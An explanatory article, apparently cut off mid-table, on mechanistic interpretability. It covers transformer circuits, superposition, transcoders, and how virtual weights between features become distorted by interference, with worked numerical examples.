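# Interference weights in transformers: virtual weights between features, and why they are hard to interpret

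## Background: how a transformer passes information, and what features and transcoders are

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost every current language model. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Its weights, the numbers in its matrices, store what it has learned and stay fixed while it runs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how such a network produces its output by studying its internals. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The comparison suggests reading the weights directly, but this has proved hard even where researchers understand the parts the weights connect.

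### One token through a small transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on English text and code. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million weights. It is a convenient example because it leaves out biases and normalisation (a rescaling step that most transformers apply before each layer), so its arithmetic is short enough to write out.

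Suppose a text has mentioned "Ralph" once, and the name appears again right after an opening quotation mark. Tokenizers often encode a name and the space before it as a single token. Without the space, the tokenizer splits the name, here into "R" and "alph". After reading "R", the model has to predict "alph".

The model first looks up "R" in an embedding matrix $W_E$, which holds a vector of 256 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and adds a second vector that encodes the position in the text. The sum is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The attention layer computes an output from this vector and adds it to the stream, and the MLP layer does the same. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Larger models repeat the attention and MLP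 steps many times (GPT-3 has 96 layers).

Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. The layer has four attention heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at the current position and $x_j$ for the stream at that position or an earlier one. Each head computes a score for the pair,

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{T}\, W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j ,$$

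divides it by 8 (the square root of the head's 64 dimensions), and passes all the scores for position $i$ through a softmax. A softmax raises $e$ to the power of each number and divides by the total, which leaves positive numbers $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head's output at position $i$ is then

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The head's four matrices occur only in these two products. The QK circuit, $W_Q^{T} W_K$, determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what information it moves from them. For the token "R", a useful QK circuit gives a high score to the earlier " Ralph", and a useful OV circuit turns the vector at that position into one that makes "alph" more likely as the next token. In one-layer models with attention but no MLP, Elhage and colleagues found heads that partly specialise in this.

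The two circuits differ in how easy they are to analyse, because everything nonlinear in a head happens when it computes the pattern $A$. Once the pattern is fixed, the rest is matrix multiplication. Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In a model with only attention layers, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

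The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles each position separately. It adds

$$W_{\text{out}}\, \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

to the stream. Here $W_{\text{in}}$ maps the 256 numbers onto 1,024 neurons, the ReLU replaces every negative value by zero, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the neurons back to 256 numbers. Because of the ReLU, nobody can fold the two matrices into one, as they can with the OV circuit.

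At the end, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into 4,096 numbers called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising one logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds relative to any other token by $e$, about 2.7.

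The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text and measured in nats. Guessing evenly among 4,096 tokens would give a loss of $\ln 4096 \approx 8.32$ nats. Turner and colleagues' model finished training at about 3.33 nats, with the loss still falling. That corresponds to a typical probability of 3.6% for the right token, the same as guessing evenly among 28 tokens. A rise of 0.01 nats lowers the typical probability by about 1% of its value.

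### Neurons, features and superposition

To interpret such a network, we need to break it into meaningful parts. The coordinates of the residual stream are poor candidates, since we could rotate all 256 axes, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to them, without changing the output. The MLP neurons look more promising because the ReLU acts on each one separately, so rotating their axes would generally change the output.

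Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, which means that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) produced this effect on purpose. They first trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP but only eight active at a time. Those neurons were mostly easy to describe. They then trained an ordinary MLP of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the wide ones. One neuron in the narrow copy had at least four roles: it responded to "own" and promoted body parts, to "they" and promoted verbs, to "together" and promoted "again" or "in", and to "upon" and promoted expressions of time. A neuron in the copy typically drew 80% of its activity from around 150 of the original neurons. That number depends on the eightfold reduction in width they chose, but they trained the copy only to match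 the original's outputs, so the mixing came from the reduction in width.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) defend neurons as units of analysis in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the smallest set of units that would reproduce subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect results, roughly as few as were needed with learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because those comparisons used the MLP's output after $W_{\text{out}}$, where the axes are arbitrary again. The result helps with explaining a single behaviour, but less with interpreting a whole network, since a neuron that is decisive for verb endings can still do unrelated work in other texts.

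A meaningful part is usually called a feature, but the term is hard to define strictly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would include a mixture such as cat-plus-car. The second, any property that people understand, is too narrow because a network might discover a chemical structure for which people have no concept yet. They worked with the third, a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. Researchers who study transformer weights use the term more practically, for an interpretable unit of the model's computation, usually one that a transcoder has learned. Each feature has a direction in the vector space, and the vector extends further along that direction when the feature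 is more active.

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so that their directions overlap. The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The model stores the number $h = a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two features. We can read back the first feature as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. These readings are correct when only one feature is active. For example, if only the first is active, with strength 1, then $h = 1$ and the readings are 1 and 0. If both are active at full strength, then $h = 0$ and both are lost. If each feature is present on one token in a hundred, independently of the other, this failure happens once in ten thousand tokens, so saving a dimension may well be worth the occasional error.

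Elhage and colleagues found that small ReLU networks learn such arrangements when features are rare enough. With five features, each absent 90% of the time, and two dimensions, the network arranged the feature directions as a pentagon. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also registers at $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$ on each of its two neighbours. A negative bias before the ReLU can remove that false reading, but it also weakens the true one. Superposition works better with more dimensions because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. A stream of 256 numbers therefore has room for far more than 256 features. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, though polysemantic neurons are what we would expect if it were true.

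### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features overlap in this way, we have to separate them before we can interpret them. The first widely used tool for this was the sparse autoencoder. It converts a vector $x$ from inside the model into a much longer list of feature activations, most of them zero, and is trained to rebuild $x$ from that list.

A transcoder has the same form and a different target. It is a wide, sparsely active substitute for an MLP layer, and it learns to give the same output as the MLP from the same input. In the version of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the equations are

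$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream as the MLP receives it, and $z$ lists the activations of the features. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$, the direction that the feature reads from the residual stream. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, the direction that it writes. The bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the level at which each feature switches on. Training minimises

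$$\| \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \|^2 + \lambda \| z \|_1 .$$

The first term penalizes any difference from the real MLP's output. The second, the sparsity penalty, sums all the activations, so an activation lowers the total loss only if it reduces the first term by more than the penalty it adds. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty relative to the first term. In a sparse autoencoder, the first term would compare the output with $x$ instead.

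That change matters for connecting features across layers. When one sparse-autoencoder feature comes before an MLP and another comes after it, the MLP's neurons and their ReLUs lie between them, so the effect of the first feature on the second varies from input to input. Transcoder features replace the MLP, so none of its neurons remain in between.

Transcoder features seem to be no less interpretable than autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the autoencoder, too small a gap to favour either. Using automated scoring, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, generally found transcoder features more interpretable at the same reconstruction error. Korznikov and colleagues knew the true vectors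 that the neurons write in their wide model, so they could measure how closely each method recovered them. The nearest transcoder vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true one, where 1 would be a perfect match, against 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder still did better when they varied the sparsity and the training method. However, 0.709 is some way from 1, and in the main comparison they gave both methods the correct number of features and the correct number active at once, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.

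Many newer transcoders replace the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain the advantage for sparse autoencoders in *Jumping Ahead*. The encoder often produces a small positive number when a feature is absent, and a ReLU keeps it. Lowering the bias by 0.5 would remove a false activation of 0.3, but it would also reduce a true activation of 2 to 1.5. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.3 and leaves the 2 unchanged. The penalty $\|z\|_1$ causes a similar problem because it reduces the strength of active features as well as their number, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced it with a count of active features. Turner and colleagues gave their transcoder 4,096 JumpReLU features and kept the older penalty, but multiplied each activation by the length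 of its decoder vector. Without that factor, training could lower the penalty without changing the output by halving an activation and doubling its decoder vector.

In a model with many layers one can train a separate transcoder for each MLP, or a single cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to that layer's MLP output and to all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ as

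$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} ,$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ are the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. One feature can thus account for an effect that separate transcoders would have to pass along a chain of features in successive layers, and the resulting circuits are much simpler. The substitute is far from exact. When Ameisen and colleagues put their largest CLT in place of all the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token agreed with the original's in 50% of test cases. They had picked cases that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the test left out the easy tokens. Per-layer transcoders did worse. Even so, whatever one reads off a CLT describes the substitute first, and the original model only as far as the two work alike.

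### From one prompt to every input

Researchers can use features to explain single outputs. Ameisen and colleagues mostly used theirs for attribution graphs, which map how the active features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues use a feature for Polish surnames to illustrate the limits of evidence from single inputs. An experiment on one text might show that this feature, located before an MLP, activates some feature after the MLP. But an English surname might activate the later feature just as well, and in other texts the Polish feature might be active while the later one is not. Testing more prompts would reduce these doubts but not eliminate them, because no one can test every text.

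A transformer's weights are the same for every text. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) contrast explaining a specific example with global circuit analysis, which describes how features interact in general. Turner and colleagues hope global analysis will let people read a network like a computer program. This requires a number for the strength of the connection between any two parts of the model, even parts many layers apart. The linear structure of the residual stream makes it possible to calculate this number.

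## 2021 to 2023: virtual weights and the first signs of interference

Every layer of a transformer influences later layers by adding to the residual stream. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues noted that this gives any two layers a direct connection, even when many other layers lie between them. To find its strength, we multiply the matrix through which the earlier layer writes by the matrix through which the later layer reads. For layers 1 and 3 the product is

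$$V = W_I^{3}\, W_O^{1} .$$

The entries of $V$ are the virtual weights. They do not depend on the input, and nobody trains them directly.

### Multiplying out a connection

Take a residual stream of only three numbers. Layer 1 has two neurons, A and B, and layer 3 has two neurons, C and D. The columns below are what A and B write, and the rows are what C and D read:

$$W_O^{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_I^{3} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

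If A has activation 3 and B has activation 1, layer 1 adds $(3, 1, 5)$ to the stream. C then receives $2 \cdot 3 + 1 \cdot 1 = 7$ and D receives $1 + 5 = 6$. Applying $V$ to the activations gives the same two numbers without using the stream. B and D both use the second and third coordinates, but the virtual weight between them is zero because the two contributions cancel.

If layer 2 then adds $(0, 0, -6)$, the total input to D drops to zero, but the virtual weight from A to D is still 2 because it covers only the direct path. This matters in practice because Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons clear information from the stream. Such a neuron writes in nearly the opposite direction to the one it reads.

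Attention heads have three reading matrices, for queries, keys and values, so an earlier layer has three sets of virtual weights to each head. We can also calculate virtual weights between tokens. The product $W_U W_E$ connects each input token directly to each output logit, and it tends to reflect which words appear next to each other, such as "Obama" often following "Barack". The product $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ connects each token that a head might attend to with each output logit. These weights are easy to read one at a time because we know what a token is, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single head has about 2.5 billion of them.

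Among the large entries for one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues also found connections that a model would be better off without. One head raised the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", but it also promoted "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the head's QK circuit handles the pair "keep" and "in", its OV circuit handles the pair "keep" and "mind", and neither handles all three words together. Elhage and colleagues called this a bug, though probably a good tradeoff overall, and did not measure how much it raised the loss. It results from the split between the two circuits rather than from superposition, but it was an early case of unwanted connections that come along with useful ones.

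### Composition scores

For two attention heads, the virtual weights form a large matrix between coordinates that mean nothing individually. Elhage and colleagues reduced each such matrix to one number, the composition score. Let $P$ be the OV circuit of the earlier head and $R$ the QK circuit of the later one. The score for how far the later head's keys depend on what the earlier head writes is

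$$\frac{\| R P \|_F}{\| R \|_F \, \| P \|_F} ,$$

where $\| \cdot \|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For queries one transposes $R$, and for values one replaces it with the later head's OV circuit. Unrelated matrices overlap a little as well, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes.

They applied the score to a two-layer model with attention but no MLPs. Only one earlier head, which attends mainly to the previous token, had a notably high score, and only with the keys of certain later heads. Those later heads were induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. This requires information at each position about the preceding token, which the earlier head supplies.

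A bug in their software made the result look cleaner than it was. The software had computed a different quantity, which responded strongly to this mechanism and filtered out most others. The corrected scores still supported the main finding but showed more composition. For example, two of the induction heads also composed with a head that attends to the last several tokens.

The score did much worse in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested it on GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Earlier experiments had established which heads in this model work together on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". Inhibition heads make a later "mover" head pay less attention to "John", so that it copies "Mary". Yet pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

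Merullo and colleagues then split the heads into smaller pieces using singular value decomposition, which expresses a head's $768 \times 768$ matrix as a sum of 64 matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. The score was much clearer for these pieces than for whole heads. In one inhibition head, a single piece's score for its connection to the mover head was five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces. A head that detects repeated tokens reached the inhibition heads mostly through two of its pieces. Presumably, incidental overlaps from the other pieces had obscured one or two working channels in the whole-head score.

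They tested the channels by removing them or varying their strength, and found that the product of the matrices did contain real information. Removing the highest-scoring piece of an inhibition head reduced the mover head's preference for "Mary" over "John" by 7–14% for three of the four heads, and made little difference for the fourth. Varying the strength of a single channel could switch which name the mover head avoided, and the switch depended on the order of the names, not on which names they were.

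The method has limits. Merullo and colleagues found no comparable channels for keys, the route that induction heads use in the two-layer model. They also started from pairs of heads that other researchers had already connected by experiment. A singular value decomposition produces no more directions than the matrix's rank, all at right angles to one another. If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, most feature directions cannot be among the directions the decomposition produces.

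### Why features in superposition distort their weights

Suppose we did know the right feature directions. Let $D$ be the matrix whose $n$ columns are the decoder vectors of $n$ earlier features, and let $E$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the encoder vectors of $n$ later ones. The virtual weights between them are

$$V = E D ,$$

an $n \times n$ matrix. Whatever activations the earlier features have, multiplying by $D$ first squeezes them into the $d$ numbers of the residual stream. $V$ can therefore have rank at most $d$, which means that its outputs vary in at most $d$ independent directions.

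The connections a model needs may have a higher rank. In the simplest case, each earlier feature should pass its value to one counterpart in the later layer and affect nothing else. $V$ should then be the identity matrix, which has rank $n$. If $n$ is larger than $d$, no choice of encoder and decoder vectors can produce this matrix, so some entries of $V$ will be wrong.

Some wanted matrices avoid this problem. If all the earlier features fed a single later one, for example, rank 1 would be enough. But all layers share the same stream, so we have to count the features of all earlier and all later layers together. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that the layers in the first half of a 50-layer transformer typically have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the layers in the second half.

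We can also count how many virtual weights can vary independently. $E$ and $D$ together contain $2nd$ numbers, but $d^2$ of these are redundant, because transforming the stream by any invertible matrix and undoing the change when reading leaves the virtual weights the same. With 4,096 features on each side and 256 dimensions, about 2.0 million adjustable numbers determine 16.8 million virtual weights, so changing one virtual weight will generally change others.

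### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon that small ReLU networks learn is small enough to check by hand. In their 2022 work on toy models, Elhage and colleagues used the network

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T} W x + b) ,$$

which should reproduce its input $x$ after squeezing it through fewer dimensions. The columns of $W$ serve both as decoder and as encoder vectors, so $W^{T}W$ contains the virtual weights. For five unit vectors arranged as a regular pentagon, numbered in order around it, these are

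$$W^{T}W \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 \\ 0.309 & 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 \\ -0.809 & 0.309 & 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 \\ -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 & 1 & 0.309 \\ 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The task calls for the identity matrix, which has rank 5. This matrix has rank 2, and all twenty of its off-diagonal entries are nonzero when they should be zero. Some are nearly as large as the correct entries on the diagonal.

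The network can still work quite well. Set every bias to $-0.309$ and switch on features at strength 1. The outputs are then:

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a single feature is active, the model recovers only that feature, at a somewhat reduced value. It recovers two active neighbours exactly, because each adds 0.309 to the other, which offsets the bias.

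When features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, are both active, each lowers the other by 0.809. That leaves each at $1 - 0.809 = 0.191$, which the bias pushes below zero, so neither appears in the output. Feature 2, which lies between them and is absent from the input, receives 0.309 from each and switches on. If each feature were active a tenth of the time, independently and always at full strength, exactly one would be active on 33% of inputs, and a pair of non-neighbours alone would be active on about 3.6%.

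Elhage and colleagues' formula for the loss explains why networks accept such arrangements. When only feature $i$ is active, at strength 1, interference costs

$$\sum_{j \neq i} I_j\, \text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2 ,$$

where $I_j$ is the importance of feature $j$. Negative overlaps cost nothing here, and a negative bias also makes small positive ones free. Without the ReLU, an overlap of either sign would add to the loss, and a linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

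So the size of a wrong virtual weight is a poor guide to the damage it does. The weight of $-0.809$ between features 1 and 3 is the larger error, but it is harmless unless both features are active. To predict the damage, we need to know how often they occur together, which we can't determine from the weights.

### How large accidental connections can get

Five features in two dimensions is an extreme case. A more realistic ratio is 4,096 earlier and 4,096 later features in a residual stream of 256 dimensions, the sizes in Turner and colleagues' small language model. The calculation below idealises this case by making each feature a vector of length 1 in a random direction, so its results are not measurements of any model.

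The inner product of two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For 256 dimensions that is $1/16$, or about 0.06. A single overlap of that size is minor, but among 16.8 million pairs, about 21,000 would exceed 0.2 in absolute value, and the largest would be around a third. A model with no purposeful connections would therefore contain thousands of virtual weights that look substantial.

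Small overlaps also accumulate. If sixteen unrelated features are active at strength 1, their accidental contributions to a later feature add up to a random number with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{16}/16 = 0.25$.

Trained directions are not random, so one might expect training to find a much better arrangement. On average it cannot, at least if all 4,096 features are to reach their counterparts at full strength. The diagonal of $V$ then adds up to $n$. In a matrix of rank $d$ with that diagonal, the squares of all entries must add up to at least $n^2/d$. The diagonal accounts for $n$ of this, which leaves the other $n(n-1)$ entries with a mean square of at least

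$$\frac{n - d}{d\,(n - 1)} .$$

For our case the square root of this bound is 0.0605, compared with 0.0625 for random directions. Training can shift the overlap to pairs of features where it does little harm, such as features that never occur together. It could also weaken or drop some features, but it can hardly lower the typical overlap while keeping them all.

Real encoder and decoder vectors differ in length, and related features often point in similar directions, so actual virtual weights will not follow these numbers closely. The estimate is still a useful warning, because a purposeful connection with a strength of 0.1 would be impossible to pick out by size from a background like this.

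### Weight superposition gets a name

Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind both the 2021 framework and the toy models, named the problem in a note on "weight superposition". The note is a few paragraphs long, and he called it preliminary. Anthropic published it on 24 May 2023 in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of short research notes.

He considered two layers that both hold features in superposition, with an ordinary weight matrix $W$ between them. Imagine the ideal weights $W^*$, which would connect the features if each had a dimension to itself. Let $v_j$ be the direction of feature $j$ in the first layer and $u_i$ the direction of feature $i$ in the second. Olah's proposal was that the real matrix is roughly the sum

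$$W \approx \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{T} .$$

To read off the connection from feature $l$ to feature $k$, we compute $u_k^{T} W v_l$. Each ideal weight $W^*_{ij}$ contributes to the answer in proportion to

$$(u_k \cdot u_i)\,(v_j \cdot v_l) .$$

A weight meant for one pair of features thus also changes the weight between any other pair whose input and output directions overlap with those of the first pair. If both layers used the pentagon, an ideal weight of 1 from feature 1 to feature 1 would add 0.309 to the weight from feature 1 to feature 2, and $0.309^2 \approx 0.10$ to the weight from feature 2 to feature 2.

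Olah also noticed that weights, unlike features, seem able to interfere helpfully. Suppose two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, $+1$ and $-1$, in both layers, and the model has to double each of them. The first feature's weight adds $2 \cdot (-1)(-1) = 2$ to the second feature's connection, which has the same sign as the weight the second feature needs, so one stored number can serve both.

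In this example, the formula also gives a larger weight than necessary. The sum is $2 + 2 = 4$, although a single weight of 2 is enough. Olah and colleagues used the same case in 2025 to explain why they had come to doubt that stored weights are simply the sum of the ideal ones. They thought the largest contribution might sometimes be a better description than the total. The rank argument holds however training arrives at the matrices, so it does not depend on which description is right.

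They also say that members of the group had discussed the need to separate the real weights from the ones that interference produces even before the 2022 work on toy models. But they lacked a language model with interpretable features on one side of a connection and something equally interpretable on the other.

### Logit weights in a one-layer language model

That became available in October 2023. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer and obtained 4,096 features, many of them easy to interpret. Since nothing follows the MLP except the unembedding, each feature has a nearly linear effect on the logits. Bricken and colleagues computed its logit weights as

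$$d_i\, W_{\text{down}}\, \pi\, L\, W_{\text{unembed}} ,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ among the neurons and $W_{\text{down}}$ is the output matrix of the MLP. The factors $\pi$ and $L$ approximate the normalisation before the unembedding: $\pi$ removes the mean and $L$ rescales. The result is a list of virtual weights from one feature to every token in the vocabulary. They shifted each list so that its median was zero, which changes no probabilities.

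One of the features responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. A histogram of its logit weights has a large hump around zero and a small one far to the right. The small hump contains the weights for Arabic characters and the fragments into which the tokenizer splits them. The histogram for a Hebrew feature has the same two humps. In both cases, a reader could draw a line between the humps and ignore everything to the left of it.

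Bricken and colleagues gave several reasons why logit weights can exaggerate what a feature does. The weights might be too small to matter at normal activations, other features might already rule out the same tokens, or the approximation to the normalisation might be poor. To check the Arabic feature's actual effect, they removed it while the model was running. The model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, while some predictions of punctuation improved. When they fixed the feature at its highest observed value, the model began to produce Arabic script. These results support the weights in the small hump, but they don't individually test any of the thousands of weights in the large one.

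The histogram for base64, an encoding that turns arbitrary data into strings of letters, digits and two symbols, is harder to divide. Tokens typical of such strings again lie to the right, but they run into the central hump without a gap. Bricken and colleagues gave a reason unrelated to superposition, which is that some purposeful weights ought to be small. The token "fr", for instance, occurs in base64 strings but is also an abbreviation for French, so it may already have a fair probability, and a model should be cautious about raising it further. Olah and colleagues later used this histogram to explain why interference is such a hard problem. Because some small weights are meaningful, one can't simply delete them all.

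The colours in these histograms show how closely each token fits the researchers' interpretation of the feature, but not whether the weight helps the model. A large weight from the Hebrew feature to an English word would look senseless, though it might be useful if the word follows Hebrew text often enough. Comparing two models gave stronger evidence.

Bricken and colleagues had trained a second transformer in the same way, with a different random seed, and the features they extracted from it also included one for Arabic. The activations of the two Arabic features had a correlation of 0.91 across about 41 million tokens, so they responded to nearly the same text. Joshua Batson, a member of the team, plotted their logit weights against each other, one point per token. The Arabic tokens formed a cluster in the top right corner, where both models had large positive weights. The other tokens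 formed a roughly round cloud in the middle, where the weight in one model was a poor predictor of the weight in the other. The correlation over all tokens was only 0.23.

The same thing happened throughout the two models. In the most striking pair, both features responded to "pone" and similar abbreviations for PLOS journals in citations, and both predicted the full stop that comes next. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. Only the full stop had a high weight in both models.

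If the weights in the cloud encoded something useful about the training text, two models trained on the same text should have had more of them in common. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the best value for these weights may be zero and that superposition prevents the model from reaching it, which they called "weight interference". Their model has the bottleneck this requires, because 4,096 features must pass through 512 neurons and then an even narrower residual stream. In 2025, Olah and colleagues reproduced the humps and the scatter plots in toy models whose correct weights they knew.

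Bricken and colleagues also raised a second explanation for the cloud. Attention, the direct path or other features may already have made most tokens so unlikely that the weights to them hardly matter. Training would then leave those weights uncorrected, and they could differ between models even without a bottleneck. The scatter plots are good evidence that most of these weights have no consistent function, but weaker evidence about where the weights come from, because they fit both explanations.

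Bricken and colleagues also tried a comparison that gives less importance to irrelevant tokens. At each position, they multiplied a feature's activation by its logit weight for the token that actually came next. Pairs of features with similar activations generally agreed on this measure too, so they were useful for predicting the same tokens. But because the measure uses only the logit weight for the correct token, it misses the probability a feature takes away from that token by wrongly raising the logits of others. To find out whether a particular weight in the cloud was harmful, they would have had to remove it alone and measure the change in loss.

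## 2024 to 2025: building virtual weights between transcoder features

The logit weights that Bricken and colleagues calculated in 2023 connect features to tokens. Connecting a feature to one in a later layer is harder if an MLP lies between them. Dunefsky and colleagues got around this with transcoders, as did Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. Both groups derived a virtual weight between features that is the same for every input.

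### An activation times a fixed number

Take a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in a later layer, at the same token position. The source has activation $a_s$ and decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_s$, and the target has encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_t$. Leaving normalisation aside for now, the number that enters the target's ReLU is its pre-activation,

$$h_t = \mathbf{e}_t \cdot x + b_t .$$

The residual stream $x$ is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, so we can take the inner product with each of these separately. The MLP in the source's layer contributes $\mathbf{e}_t \cdot \text{MLP}(x')$, where $x'$ is the stream as that MLP received it. If the transcoder imitates the MLP well, we can put its output in place of the MLP's:

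$$\mathbf{e}_t \cdot \text{MLP}(x') \approx \sum_{s} a_s\, (\mathbf{d}_s \cdot \mathbf{e}_t) + \text{constant} .$$

The constant comes from the transcoder's output bias. Each source feature contributes $a_s$ times $\mathbf{d}_s \cdot \mathbf{e}_t$. Dunefsky and colleagues call $a_s$ input-dependent and $\mathbf{d}_s \cdot \mathbf{e}_t$ input-invariant. The input-invariant factor is the virtual weight, and anyone with the two transcoders can compute it without running the model.

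With sparse-autoencoder features on either side of an MLP, no such split exists. Suppose a single neuron lies between a source feature and a target feature. The source adds 2 to the neuron's input, and the neuron passes its output to the target with a weight of 1. If the rest of the stream adds 1, the neuron's output rises from 1 to 3 and the target gains 2. If the rest of the stream adds $-3$, the neuron's input rises from $-3$ to $-1$, so its output stays at zero and the target gains nothing.

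Transcoder features also have a ReLU, and Ge and colleagues ask why it doesn't make the weights between features vary with the input. The ReLU is inside the source and target features rather than between them, so it has already acted by the time we measure $a_s$. MLP neurons could also serve as endpoints, with equally fixed weights between them, but most of them would be polysemantic. Ge and colleagues call this property of having fixed weights "edge invariance". If a source was the main cause of a target's activity in one text, we can largely expect the target to be active whenever the source is, unless features with negative weights to the target are also active.

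The same calculation works for tokens. Multiplying the embedding matrix by a target feature's encoder vector gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. Dunefsky and colleagues call these scores the feature's de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". All come from European surnames, mostly Polish ones, so we can guess what the feature responds to before looking at any text. This should work best in the first layer, because features in later layers may depend mainly on what earlier layers have added to the stream, rather than on the embedding.

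### Adding up the decoders of a cross-layer feature

Features of a cross-layer transcoder need one change to the formula, because each has several decoder vectors. A target at layer $\ell_t$ reads the stream just before that layer's MLP adds its output. It therefore receives what a source at layer $\ell_s$ writes from its own layer up to, but not including, layer $\ell_t$. Ameisen and colleagues accordingly define the virtual weight as

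$$V_{st} = \Big( \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \mathbf{d}_s^{\,\ell} \Big) \cdot \mathbf{e}_t ,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that the source writes at layer $\ell$.

For example, suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, the source feature is at layer 2, and the target feature is at layer 5 with encoder vector $(1, 2, -1)$.

| Layer written to | Decoder vector | Inner product with the encoder | Part of the virtual weight? |
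|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $(1, 0, 1)$ | 0 | yes |
| 3 | $(0, 1, -1)$ | 3 | yes |
| 4 | $(2, 0, 0)$ | 2 | yes |
| 5 | $(1, 1, 0)$ | 3 | no |

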